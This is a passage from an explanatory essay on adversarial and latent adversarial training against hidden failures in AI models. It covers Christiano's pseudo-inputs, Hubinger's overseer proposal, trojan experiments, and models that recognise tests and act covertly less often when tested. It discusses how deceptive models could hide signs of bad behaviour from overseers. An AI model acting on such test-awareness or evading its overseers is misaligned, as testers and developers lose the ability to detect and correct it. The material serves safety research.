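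The adversary would still miss failures. Christiano imagines a model whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a second year would find only one more. One way he proposes to make the adversary's task easier is to let it describe an input instead of constructing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input.

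The kinds of description the adversary can use have to be limited. For example, the description "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, so no model could pass. Christiano requires that a good model can easily enough behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the adversary can easily find one on which a bad model fails.

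Hubinger replaces the strict limit with a weighting, so that likely situations count for more. If the adversary proposes a description $\alpha$, the penalty for the model $M$ is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an input from deployment, $\alpha(x)$ means that it fits the description, and $C(M,x)$ means that the model behaves unacceptably on it. If there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear, and a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did, the penalty is 0.009. A disastrous response to a one-in-a-billion situation adds almost nothing.

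Both probabilities have to come from an overseer. In Hubinger's plan, the overseer is an "amplified" version of the same model, with extra help, including from humans at least at first. The adversary is also an amplified version, so if the model is already deceptive, both may be too. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version as the overseer and checking often enough that the model can't become deceptive between checks.

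The overseer must also correctly predict how the model would behave in a situation the overseer cannot create. It can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to work out from the model's internal structure what the model would do. Hubinger therefore thinks the plan depends heavily on transparency tools, which are methods for understanding what a network is computing, and on whether those tools still work when a model is trying to mislead the overseer. The overseer would also have to rule out the possibility that a model with no plan to deceive anyone now might form one when it has more information or more time to think.

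Another risk is that a network trained on the overseer's verdict can lower its penalty by removing the sign of bad behaviour that the overseer looks for, without changing the behaviour itself. Similarly, a classifier trained against one-step attacks can distort its gradients instead of becoming robust. Hubinger's plan needs the overseer to catch a model before it becomes deceptive, because a deceptive model would have a reason to hide the signs.

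Withheld failures may leave signs inside a network. Christiano argues that a failure requiring skill can't depend entirely on parts of the network that training never uses, because parts become skilful only through training. A model that could mislead its developers competently would therefore have to use abilities that it also uses during training. This argument doesn't apply to accidental failures, which require no skill.

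### Attacking the network's internal activations

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to avoid having to find the input. The adversary alters the numbers inside the network, called activations, while the network processes an ordinary input. Split the network into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a late part $g$, which turns those activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$. Latent adversarial training adds it to the activations instead, and minimises

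$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$, the correct answer $y_i$ and the limit $\epsilon$ play the same parts as in the training of image classifiers.

A network might have one activation that is 1 when the input contains a secret trigger and 0 otherwise, and misbehave when this activation exceeds 0.5. An adversary that can only change inputs has to find the trigger, but one that can change activations only has to add 0.6 to the right one. Training then penalises the network for misbehaving. Real networks may spread the signal over many activations, or require a change larger than the allowed $\epsilon$. The adversary can also create combinations of activations that no real input would produce, and training against those may waste capacity.

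Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on trojans, which are hidden failures that make a network respond wrongly to a specific trigger. They planted the trojans, then continued training on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations.

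The first test used an image classifier with eight trojans. Four responded to a patch pasted onto the picture, and four to something that occurred naturally in some photographs. The researchers also tried 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They trained with changes of different sizes and plotted the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images. Latent training's improvement in the area under that curve exceeded that of ordinary adversarial training by these percentages.

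| Task | Attacks absent from training | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 68% | 68% (patches), 1.5% (natural features) |
| Text | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The text task used Ziegler and colleagues' data on injuries, with their human-written attacks as the new attacks. The small gain there may partly reflect a strong comparison method, because the ordinary adversarial training already altered an early internal layer, the numerical representations of words. The percentages compare two improvements, so many failures can remain even when the percentage is large. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to alter by trying several and looking for good ordinary and robust performance, but a developer facing an unknown failure couldn't check robustness to it.

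Most of the image classifiers that the researchers saved during ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than before that training. Both ordinary and latent adversarial training sometimes made a 7-billion-parameter language model more likely to respond to its trojan. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training can hide a deliberately planted behaviour in a language model instead of removing it.

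The evidence therefore supports using latent training to catch some failures without knowing their triggers, at least for patches on images. It is weaker for failures that a model develops by itself, because the researchers planted the trojans by training on particular examples. A failure that arose in another way might be harder to set off by changing one layer.

### When the model recognises the test

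A model that can recognise its tests can withhold a failure without a cryptographic trigger. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules. After the training, covert actions were much rarer in tests but did not disappear. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition made covert actions less likely.

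This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so at a rate $q$ when it thinks a situation is real. If it recognises a share $r$ of its tests, the measured rate is

$$(1-r)\,q$$

With $q = 10\%$ and $r = 20\%$, testers measure a rate of 8%. If training raises $r$ to 90% and leaves $q$ unchanged, the measured rate falls to 1%, although the model behaves exactly as before in situations it thinks are real. The measured rate also falls to 1% if training lowers $q$ to 1.25% and leaves $r$ unchanged. The first model resembles policy C and the second is closer to policy B, but testers can't distinguish them by the overall score.

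Testers could separate the two cases by looking only at the tests that the model mistook for real situations, if they could identify those tests. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but it could also recognise one without writing so. The unrecognised tests may also differ from the others, for example by being simpler or offering less opportunity for covert action. Changing only whether the model believes it is being tested gives better evidence, provided that the change doesn't also alter how it reasons about the task.

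Models would be less likely to recognize more realistic tests, but the tests also have to be safe to run. For example, a test of whether a model would misuse access to a real company's systems usually has to use a simulated company, and the model may notice the difference. When individual mistakes do little damage, developers can check a sample of the model's work after deployment and train on any failures they find, so failures that testing missed can be corrected fairly soon. This doesn't work when the first failure could be catastrophic, the case Ziegler and colleagues had in mind when they chose their text filter as a test.
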